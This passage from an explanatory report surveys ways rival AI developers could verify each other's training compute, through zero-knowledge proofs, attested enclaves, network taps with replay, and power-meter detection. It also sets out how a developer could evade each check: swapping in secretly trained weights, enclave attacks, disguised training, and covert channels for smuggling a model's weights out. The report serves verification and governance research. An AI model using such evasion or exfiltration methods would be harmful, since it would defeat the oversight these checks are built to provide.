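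Lying about compute is easier to detect than most other kinds of cheating. Alder would publish a compute ceiling in advance, and each proof would include a running total and a check that the total was still below the ceiling. To hide compute, Alder would have to use a larger model, more data, or more steps than it declared. A larger model doesn't fit the committed weights, and extra steps create extra network traffic. If Alder trains on α times as much data as it declared, only a fraction 1/α of its inputs belong to the committed dataset, and Q random checks catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). If it uses twice the declared data, seven checks have a 99% chance of catching it. The compute checks would cost about $15,000 to $25,000 in total.

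But these checks cover only compute used within the recorded run. Suppose Alder secretly trained a much better model in another data centre and, halfway through the declared run, replaced the current weights with the secret ones. Only one step would be false, because every later step would follow correctly from the new weights. With 1,000 challenges, the verifier would miss that step 99% of the time. To be certain of catching it, the verifier would need a proof of every step, which at $14,000 each comes to $1.4 billion, or 14 times the cost of the training.

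An even simpler method, which would leave no false step, is for Alder to commit to the secret model as its starting weights. The basic protocol proves that training began from the committed weights but not that those weights were random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of where the starting weights came from among the later upgrades. It would close this gap, but the swap halfway through would still be possible.

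Honest developers might also fail a challenge. Chips occasionally make errors without reporting them, and a training run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000. When Alder repeats an affected step, the error doesn't recur, so the new values may not match the published roots. If 120 steps out of 100,000 contain such an error, 300 whole-step challenges have about a 30% chance of hitting at least one. The verifier would have to tolerate a few failures, and a cheat could then blame a falsified step on the hardware. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to distinguish hardware errors from falsified steps.

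### Measured and projected costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2–10% to the cost of training. They measured the largest component, the cost of making the chips compute in a fixed order, but only on a much smaller model. They projected the other components.

| Component | Added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of operations | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 chips |
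| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for optimised software; an early version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | under 0.1% | Projected |
| Answering challenges | about 0.3% | Projected |

The overhead would probably exceed 8.2% for the longer texts that developers now use, since it rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. The measurement left out tensor parallelism, in which several chips in a server share the work of each layer. With current software, a fixed order would reduce the bandwidth for the exchange between those chips by at least 64%. The paper proposes new software that would avoid the loss, but nobody has written it yet.

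Storage could also become expensive. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. Alder could instead save occasional copies and recompute the steps in between when challenged. If it cannot produce the values for a challenged step, the verifier must count that as a failure, since Alder could otherwise delete whatever it did not want to prove.

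The price of a proof is less certain than the training overhead. The estimate assumes that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which may be optimistic for this kind of arithmetic, and that each product takes 90 constraints, though the true figure could be 50 to 150. The $14,000 proof of a "full step" also assumes a slice of 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D means nearly 16 trillion tokens, or about 156 million in each of 100,000 steps. The change to each weight is a sum of contributions from every token in the step, so the proof would have to cover either a very small part of the step or much longer sums.

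The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. The schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which traces errors back through the model to find out how to change each weight. Nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a complete language model with the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million weights. If proving the backward pass turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need a new design.

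### Training that the design does not cover

Much of current frontier training falls outside the basic design:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** send each token to a few specialised parts of the network and skip the rest. The model chooses the parts as it runs, so Alder can't declare the exact computation in advance. It would have to commit to every choice and prove that the model made it by the declared rule.
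- **Reinforcement learning** trains a model on answers that the model has itself generated. Alder would have to prove how the model produced those answers and how it scored them. If a second model did the scoring, Alder would have to prove that model's training too.
- **Runs across several data centres** may use network links that belong to different companies. The verifier would need a recording device on every link and a way to reconcile their records.
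- **Traffic inside a server** doesn't pass through the network device, so for some of the work there is no outside record.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think all of these could be added without a redesign. But DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixture-of-experts models, and a growing share of frontier models' capabilities comes from reinforcement learning. California's threshold counts compute from reinforcement learning, so a developer could prove that its pre-training compute was below the threshold when its total was above it.

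### Proving which model gave an answer

Proofs about finished models are much closer to practical use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model gave a particular answer. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. The provider commits to the weights once and then supplies a proof with each reply, so a customer can tell if someone has substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

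The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference across the test runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 21 seconds on a single processor thread. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

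The team also proved in the proof assistant Lean that the protocol accepts only true statements and doesn't reveal private data. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Rivals could use FlashProve to enforce a testing rule. If Alder committed to a model and an evaluator tested it, Birch could send questions to Alder's public service and check a proof that the answers came from that model. The proof would not show how Alder had trained the model or whether Alder was using a stronger one internally.

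Training is harder to prove than inference because it involves about three times as many operations per token and changes the weights at every step. FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. If the prover had to make a new commitment after each of 100,000 training steps, the commitments alone would take more than seven years at the same speed.

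Rounding is also less of a problem for proofs of inference than for proofs of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it acceptable for a proof of inference to use simplified arithmetic, since the aim is to show that a given model produced the answer. A proof of training has to reproduce the developer's sequence of weights, in which each step starts from the rounded results of the previous one.

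The biggest difference is how much there is to prove. A customer who doubts one answer needs a proof only for that answer, but a claim about a training run depends on every step. Even if the overhead for training fell to 72-fold, proving all of a $100 million run would cost about $7 billion.

### What rivals learn from a perfect proof

The statement that a zero-knowledge proof establishes can itself contain trade secrets. In the June design, the public record includes the number of steps, the training schedule and some of the settings. Competitors can also infer the number of layers from the length of the chain of roots. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that regulators already require developers to disclose the number of layers and the model's approximate size. Regulators keep such information confidential, but here competitors would read it.

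The running compute total would reveal still more. A run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP over 100,000 steps uses 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP per step. If a rival guessed that each step covered 150 million tokens, it could divide the FLOP per step by six times the number of tokens and estimate that the model had about 420 billion weights, close to the true figure of 405 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. If Alder publishes its roots as the run proceeds, everyone can also see when the run started, how fast it is going and when it stops for repairs.

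Alder could avoid most of this by sending the roots only to the verifier, hiding the total in a commitment and proving that the total is below the ceiling. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a design for proving smaller training jobs, similarly hides the training examples and weight changes, and reveals only some fingerprints, the agreed budgets and whether the job complied with the policy. If someone needs a rough count, the developer can supply it through commitments that can be added together, such as Pedersen's. Rivals could use these commitments to build a joint total from proven figures.

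The specification also needs protection. The published formula hashes it without adding a random number, so a rival could test guesses by hashing them. The specification includes the seeds that control data shuffling. Guessing is infeasible if these are long and random, but many programmers use a short seed such as 42.

*zkLLMPoT* requires the verifier to know the model's architecture, which frontier developers usually keep secret. The verifier also chooses the test texts and learns the model's exact score on them. An unusually good score on one text is a standard sign that the model trained on it, and Liang and colleagues present this check as a feature for auditors. A rival acting as verifier could use it to find out whether Cedar had trained on a particular archive. The developers would have to agree on who chooses the texts, and reveal only whether the model passed.

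## Attested chips and the Anthropic enclave trial

Zero-knowledge proofs of training take a lot of computation, partly because they don't require the verifier to trust the developer's hardware. Rivals who are willing to trust the hardware can use less computation by having the chip sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running. In recent measurements, running AI workloads this way slowed them by 1% to 13%.

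### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that is closed even to the computer's operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never receives, and stops other software from changing that memory. Newer enclaves hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. With Nvidia's H100 and its successors, the protection also covers the AI chip, and the hardware encrypts traffic between that chip and the main processor.

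An outsider can check what is running in an enclave through a chain of steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it records a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expected.

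A hash only identifies a program, so someone still has to read the code and decide whether it is acceptable.

### The trial

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial was a rehearsal for evaluations in which the institute would want to keep its biology questions confidential and Anthropic would want to protect its model's weights. Beers and Toner (2025) add in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that a company that saw an auditor's questions could train its model on them.

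According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial used public material in place of each side's secrets. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's questions. Each side kept its material on its own server, next to a mock version with the same format and invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions. Both organisations then reviewed the code, could check the enclave's attestation, and signed their approval. The servers sent the model and questions only after both had signed. The encrypted data went to an enclave in Microsoft's Azure cloud that combined an AMD processor with an H100. The enclave ran the test, returned the results to the researcher, and shut down.

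Either side could refuse any computation. Anthropic saw the test code but not the questions, and the institute did not get the weights. But the researcher could see the model's architecture, which a frontier developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined was working on a way to hide it.

By OpenMined's figures, writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run, and rivals with secret code would probably need much longer. Beers and Toner say that running the test took "under two hours", but they don't explain the difference.

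The trial provides little evidence about frontier systems, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the enclave only ran a finished model. Trask and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information.

Enclaves have since become usable for larger jobs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models with just over 40 billion weights on eight Nvidia B200 chips in one machine. Training was 10–13% slower than without the protection, entirely because the hardware had to encrypt traffic between the chips. Well-configured inference was 1–3% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They measured speed, not security, and left out the traffic between machines that any frontier training run depends on.

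A separate project, AICert, has produced signed records of training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how it uses the security module found in most servers to tie a model's weights to the code, data and amount of compute that produced them. AICert covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and nobody had audited it.

### Attesting every step of a joint run

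An ordinary attestation covers the software an enclave started with, not what happened over the following weeks, so a participant in federated learning could start with the agreed program and still skip a data-cleaning step in one round. Ordinary enclaves also keep some keys in memory, so an attacker who can read that memory may be able to forge statements.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems with an "exclave", which protects a computation from interference but doesn't hide it from the machine's operator. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor.

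After each step, the exclave produces a signed record with hashes of the input, the code and the output. The output of one step has to match the input of the next, so an auditor can join the records into a graph that leads from each dataset to the finished model. If Cedar changes its dataset between rounds, the hash changes. The graph has the wrong shape if Cedar skips the cleaning step or the aggregator leaves out Birch's update. The auditor needs only the hashes and the approved code, not the data. In a simulation with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, checking all the records took 19 seconds.

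Guo and colleagues tested the system with four participants and six small models, the largest being GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Training slowed by less than 12% in every case. They couldn't change AMD's proprietary firmware, so they imitated exclaves using AMD's existing enclaves, with slightly weaker security. They assume that nobody carries out an advanced physical attack on the hardware.

Since an exclave hides nothing, whoever runs the aggregator could read every update. Guo and colleagues suggest combining the system with secure aggregation, so that masks keep the updates secret while the records show where the updates came from. That would provide evidence that an update came from the declared training procedure, the claim Rizzini and colleagues considered hardest to implement. But the records can't show that Cedar did no other training.

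### Signing the figure that enters the sum

Attestation could also tie a reported compute count to the computation that was actually run, which secure aggregation does not do. Each of Cedar's machines would run an agreed metering program in an enclave alongside the secret training code. At the end of the quarter, the program would make a Pedersen commitment to the number of operations it had counted, and the chip would sign the commitment together with the date. Without the date, Cedar could reuse a signed commitment from a quarter in which it had done less computation.

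The group can multiply the commitments from everyone's machines and check the announced sum against the product, as before. If Cedar's machines counted 30 units and Cedar entered 20, the check fails. Rivals never see the 30, but they could learn how many machines Cedar has by counting the signed commitments. Another enclave could prevent this by adding up the counts and signing a single commitment for the whole company.

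Metering is a weak point. The H100 has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates them the weakest against a determined cheat of three proposed ways to meter compute, because firmware can access them.

Even perfect metering would miss Cedar's secret data centre from the earlier example, because only the declared machines would sign. Cedar could also hide work on a declared machine by switching off the protected mode, a setting on Nvidia's chips. If a machine's signed records cover 1,500 of the about 2,190 hours in a quarter, the other 690 need an explanation. The group would therefore still need compute accounting, starting from a list of every chip.

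### What a rival has to trust

Whoever controls the manufacturer's keys could certify a chip that doesn't exist. This is awkward when a developer designs its own chips, as Google does, because its rivals would have to rely on its signature. In the trial, Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestations. Others could run them, but the participants would have to trust whoever did.

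The machine's physical security is a bigger problem. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who fear that someone at the cloud company might read their data. Between rival developers, the party that might cheat is the machine's owner, who has unlimited time to tamper with it.

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves under such conditions. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail, a cheap physical attack that takes about three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which an owner has. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the underlying weakness is in how processors encrypt memory, so a proper fix needs new hardware. Guarded data centres resist such attacks better because the attacker has to install a device in the machine. The guards may reassure a cloud customer,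 but they wouldn't reassure Birch, because Cedar employs them.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), presented in September, describes another physical attack that can forge attestations on Intel's enclaves. The latest attack, Mior, dates from November and affects AMD's enclaves. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Mior lets someone who controls a server's basic software read and change protected memory and fake the signed report. The researchers demonstrated it on a current AMD processor and think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August and planned to send server makers a further update in December. The OpenMined trial and VerifiableFL both relied on this AMD technology.

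The group can refuse future attestations from machines that haven't installed the updates, but the updates can't restore confidence in statements already signed. A compute figure signed in the spring would now be open to doubt, because Cedar might have known about the flaw before it became public.

A genuine attestation may also come from a different machine than the verifier thinks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. None stopped attacks that redirect the connection to a compromised machine after the client has verified a legitimate one. Response time can at least put an upper limit on a chip's distance. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of it.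 Ansari rates software versions of this location check as a near-term option.

Ansari argues that hardware is secure enough if breaking it costs more than complying or leaves evidence. Laboratory attacks on individual chips would be hard to repeat thousands of times. Cheaper attacks weaken this argument. At three minutes per server, tampering with 2,500 servers holding 20,000 chips would take 125 hours, though it would be difficult to hide from the staff. Ansari expects commercial firms to attack mainly through software. A frontier developer has more money and expertise than most firms, so its rivals should plan for physical attacks too.

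### Open designs and shared control

One way to reduce dependence on the manufacturer is to publish the design of a chip's security features for every party to inspect. The parties would also have to scan finished chips to check that they match the design. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem and warn that insecure chips already in use may need replacing.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG, that would move the checking to a separate guarantee processor, ideally an open-source one. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with one of these processors. Everything going to or from the chip would pass through the processor, which could count operations, check them against a rule and sign the result. Rivals would then have to trust a simpler processor that they had all inspected, although they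 would still need to monitor its manufacture.

An enclosure that can be opened is still adequate for verification if tampering with many devices would leave visible traces, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). If Cedar had tampered with 5% of its enclosures, inspecting 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. To enforce rules about a chip's future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip when someone tried to open it.

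The parties could also share control over the rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the processor accept new firmware only if k of n authorised parties have signed it. With six developers and k = 4, any four could impose a rule on the other two, and any three could block a new rule. With k = 6, a single developer could block any update, including an urgent security fix, and the chips might stop working after three months without an update. To limit the pressure this would create, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size.

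Some proposals go further and would require every designated party to sign its approval before a large training run could begin. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen if a party doesn't answer. Among companies, this requirement would also give each developer a veto over its competitors' products, which would be hard to defend under competition law.

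Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale that runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". None of those that rivals would need here gets the top rating:

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation built on existing commercial enclaves | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands determined attackers | Requires R&D |
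| Enclaves that attest AI workloads for a regulator | Requires R&D |
| Metering of operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Claims signed by a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several key holders | Speculative |

"Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari's assessment of enclaves is based partly on the claim that they can't protect several AI chips working together, which is out of date since the test on eight B200s. However, the attacks published since April give reason to trust enclaves less.

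Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guarantee processors to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier training. If manufacturers started now, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Retrofitting servers, for example by replacing a network card with one that contains a guarantee processor, would be faster, but an owner could disconnect such a part more easily than one built into the chip.

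## Network taps, replay and power meters

Rivals who don't want to wait for new chips can monitor existing ones from outside by recording a data centre's network traffic and power use. These records can help show whether a cluster did any training that its owner hasn't declared, which secure aggregation cannot show.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A developer needs compute accounting to show that it did no undeclared training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* divides this accounting into two tasks. The developer has to prove that none of its declared jobs contributed to a forbidden run, and that the compute used by these jobs adds up to the full capacity of its data centres.

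Suppose Cedar has a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so Cedar has 43.8 million chip-hours to explain.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 28 |
| Declared training runs | 9 |
| Repairs, tests and idle time | 4 |
| Unexplained | 2.8 |

At half of peak speed, the unexplained chip-hours are enough for 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of the EU's threshold. Cedar may simply keep poor records, but its rivals would want to know whether that was the reason. They would also have to check the other rows. If answering customers took only 21 million chip-hours, Cedar had another 7 million for a secret run, enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

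A verifier has to find out what the declared jobs were and how long they needed to run. It can learn both by repeating a sample of the jobs, and it can use a power meter to check whether supposedly idle chips were in use.

### From the cable to the replay

The most detailed plan for such a system comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and has hostile states in mind rather than companies. The system would work in five steps:

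1. A network tap, a small device attached to a cable, copies the traffic that passes through it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the signed hashes to the verifier. The developer stores the traffic itself, so confidential data never leaves the site.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the data behind them.
4. A separate computer with no outside connection repeats the work. Given the recorded question and the declared model, for example, it should produce the recorded answer.
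5. The computer releases a result in a format that both sides have agreed on, such as whether the sampled jobs matched.

The taps record all traffic, but the verifier checks only a small part of it. As with challenges to a training proof, the number of samples needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the amount of traffic.

Cankaya wants the records to identify every pass through a model, and expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the share of compute spent on training, would not stop covert development. Secure aggregation could deliver such totals and shares. The total is the relevant figure for a simple compute ceiling, but rivals would still need the detailed records to believe it.

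A successful replay shows that the declared job produces the declared result, but not that the declaration accurately describes what the cluster was doing. Baker and colleagues would therefore add constraints that are hard to meet with an invented declaration. For instance, the training data would have to be in a verifiably random order, and any model serving requests at large scale would need a declared training history. It is still unclear which constraints would be sufficient.

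Cankaya's system does not have to make cheating impossible. A member of an agreement who cheats wants to stay undetected, and this kind of cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > G,

where p is the probability of detection, L the loss from getting caught and G the expected gain. If a secret run would be worth $2 billion to Cedar and the verifier would catch it half the time, the loss has to exceed $4 billion. A state that discovers a violation can abandon the treaty and resume the race. Companies would probably have to write a penalty into their agreement, because existing fines are too low. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover comes to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

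As with training proofs, some mismatches will come from hardware errors rather than cheating. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya recommends measuring the normal false-alarm rate before the system is used, and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. The paper does not specify what those investigations should be.

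The whole system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. But it depends on physical security. Someone has to monitor who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, and sensors have to detect any radio or acoustic signals that could carry data past the taps. Cedar's rivals would therefore need their own inspectors and sensors inside its buildings.

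### Taps that need no trusted chip

Each side has reason to distrust a tap that the other built, because Cedar's might skip some of the traffic and Birch's might send Cedar's secrets out along with the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes routing all traffic between the data centre and the outside world through a gateway in which each side can check the other's components.

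The gateway hashes the contents of each packet. It also overwrites parts of the packet's header (the delivery information at the front), because some header fields can hold arbitrary values and could carry hidden messages. The replacement values must be random and neither side may control them, so the gateway combines random numbers that both sides have committed to. Packet timing could also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.

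The hashes travel to the verifier through a separate optical fibre. On the way, a passive splitter, which divides the light between two fibres, gives the developer an identical copy. The developer can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else has left the building. The splitter contains no chip to tamper with, so both sides can rely on it after a physical inspection.

Some capacity to send out hidden information would remain. Replay has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers, since chips don't always round in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a secret one-terabyte model in under three days. The other remaining channels are far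 smaller. False reports of hardware failure, for instance, could carry about one kilobit a day, so sending out the same model would take roughly 18 million years.

Making the answers exactly reproducible would close most of the larger gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this for its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed. If other developers' systems can do the same, the fixed order of operations that training proofs require would also make replay much stricter.

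A gateway at the edge of the data centre can make it hard to get a secretly trained model out unnoticed, but it can't detect the training inside and doesn't limit incoming data. Taps on the cables between the servers would record more of the computation, and the team is preparing a separate paper on them.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. The team's simulation, written in Python, processed about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have rewritten headers at full speed using programmable network switches, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a small demonstration in a few months. They also want specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

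### Whose computer repeats the work

The computer that replays the samples has to handle the developer's weights, code and customer data, so it matters a great deal who controls it.

Suppose Birch supplies the computer for checking Cedar. Birch can then be sure which program is running and examine whether it trains a model or only uses one. But Cedar has to load its secrets onto a machine that its competitor chose. Cedar can limit how much data leaves the machine, which protects the weights better than ideas. If the machine could leak one kilobit per second, copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but copying a five-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 40 seconds.

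Alternatively, Cedar could replay the work on its own computer. Birch would see only commitments to the recorded traffic and to the results of the replay, and would check that they match. Cedar's secrets would be much safer, but Birch could no longer inspect the program. A match would prove only that some program turns these inputs into these outputs, and that program might be training a model.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 proposal by Reuter and colleagues, deals with this by limiting the size of each task. The developer has to divide all the recorded traffic into separate tasks, each of which satisfies

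input ≤ a, output ≤ b, compute ≤ c.

The verifier can test these limits without knowing what the tasks are about. The developer commits beforehand to a fixed set of weights and code. Every task has to start from that set, so only new data counts as input.

Answering a question easily meets such limits, since even a conversation of a million tokens is only about two megabytes. A training step, however, needs the weights from the previous step and a record of earlier changes that guides the next one. For a model with a trillion weights, this data comes to roughly ten terabytes, five million times the size of the conversation. A developer could avoid passing it between tasks by treating the whole run as one task, but that task would exceed the limit on compute. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their test while performing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm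 designed for the purpose.

Much depends on that last claim, because today's algorithms were not designed to get past such limits. The limits must also be loose enough to allow legitimate tasks, such as processing long videos, and each increase makes cheating easier. The test works by ruling out all frontier training, so it can't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one.

Cankaya prefers an arrangement in which neither side has to trust the other's computer. Fast machines would do the heavy computing, while much simpler devices would compute the hashes, compare results and control what leaves the room. Several devices from different sources would repeat the security-critical steps, so that one compromised device would stand out. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the replay once they become efficient enough.

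### The rhythm of a training run

Power meters need no access to data. In each training step, the chips first compute, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. In a large run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. Inference has no such steady rhythm because requests keep entering and leaving the queue.

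The rhythm of power draw during training drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead uses a tracker that follows the most likely path of the frequency over time, a technique borrowed from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

The tracker was tested on simulated readings from a meter outside the operator's control that measures the power of a whole facility. One large job accounted for 90% of the peak power, while eight small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. The tracker had to tell from five minutes of readings whether the large job was training or inference. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the inference cases. The meter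 needs to take only two readings per second.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an honest operator would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings from a whole day, which let them lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run. A group that monitored 50 data centres every day would still get about 18 false alarms a year, few enough to investigate individually.

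The team then tried eight ways of concealing a run, and only one defeated the tracker. The strongest form of that method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the tracker still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. A run that lasts for months gives the verifier many more chances to detect it, although a run that escapes detection on one day may well escape on the next. Concealment also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality in small-scale training. If the same were true at the frontier, hiding a $100 million run would cost another $93–267 million.

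These figures all come from a model of a data centre, and the team itself had to choose many of the inference settings. The tracker detects any regular cycle, so other work with a rhythm similar to training would raise a false alarm. It looks for synchronous training, in which all the chips move through each step together.

### Learning what permitted work looks like

A sensor closer to the chip picks up much more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe sampling a chip's supply cables at 10 megahertz distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In another study, using the chip's own activity counters gave 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. A verifier would also have to trust the operator's hardware to report those counters accurately.

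These classifiers learn from examples of training runs, so a disguise missing from those examples can cause them to misclassify a workload. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested unfamiliar models and unfamiliar disguises, and found that the disguises were the main problem.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes software that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson put a coil, which measures current without touching the wire, around an AI chip's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. After learning from the idle and inference recordings, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

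Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on them.

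The monitor's reliability depends on the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, an obvious failure. A recording that secretly included training was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. This is the problem of input truth again. Before trusting the monitor, a verifier would have to establish what the chip was doing during the recording, for example by replaying the work.

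Power readings reveal less commercial information than network traffic does. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, points out that coarse measurements can be an advantage when the parties worry about leaking such information. A rival could still use the readings to work out how long each of Cedar's training steps takes and estimate how many of its chips are busy, so the developers might prefer a sealed meter that reports only alarms.

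### Verifying inference only, or training too

Many researchers want to verify inference first, because a cluster shown to do nothing but inference cannot be hosting a large training run. The workshop's participants thought that proving which model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since it also helps a company detect tampering by its own staff. They left evidence about training, such as how much compute a run used, to future research.

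Limits on data traffic may be a simple way to start. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous lists of changes to the weights, while chips that answer questions mostly exchange text. If each rack of servers could send no more than 10 megabytes per second, sending one full set of changes to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take more than a day. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on AI chips to test whether such limits block training. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, combines these limits with a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen group of chips. Neither approach requires anyone to read or replay the traffic.

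Better compression weakens these limits. With the compression the Covenant-72B network achieved, the same exchange would take about 45 minutes, and nobody knows how much training algorithms can shorten it further.

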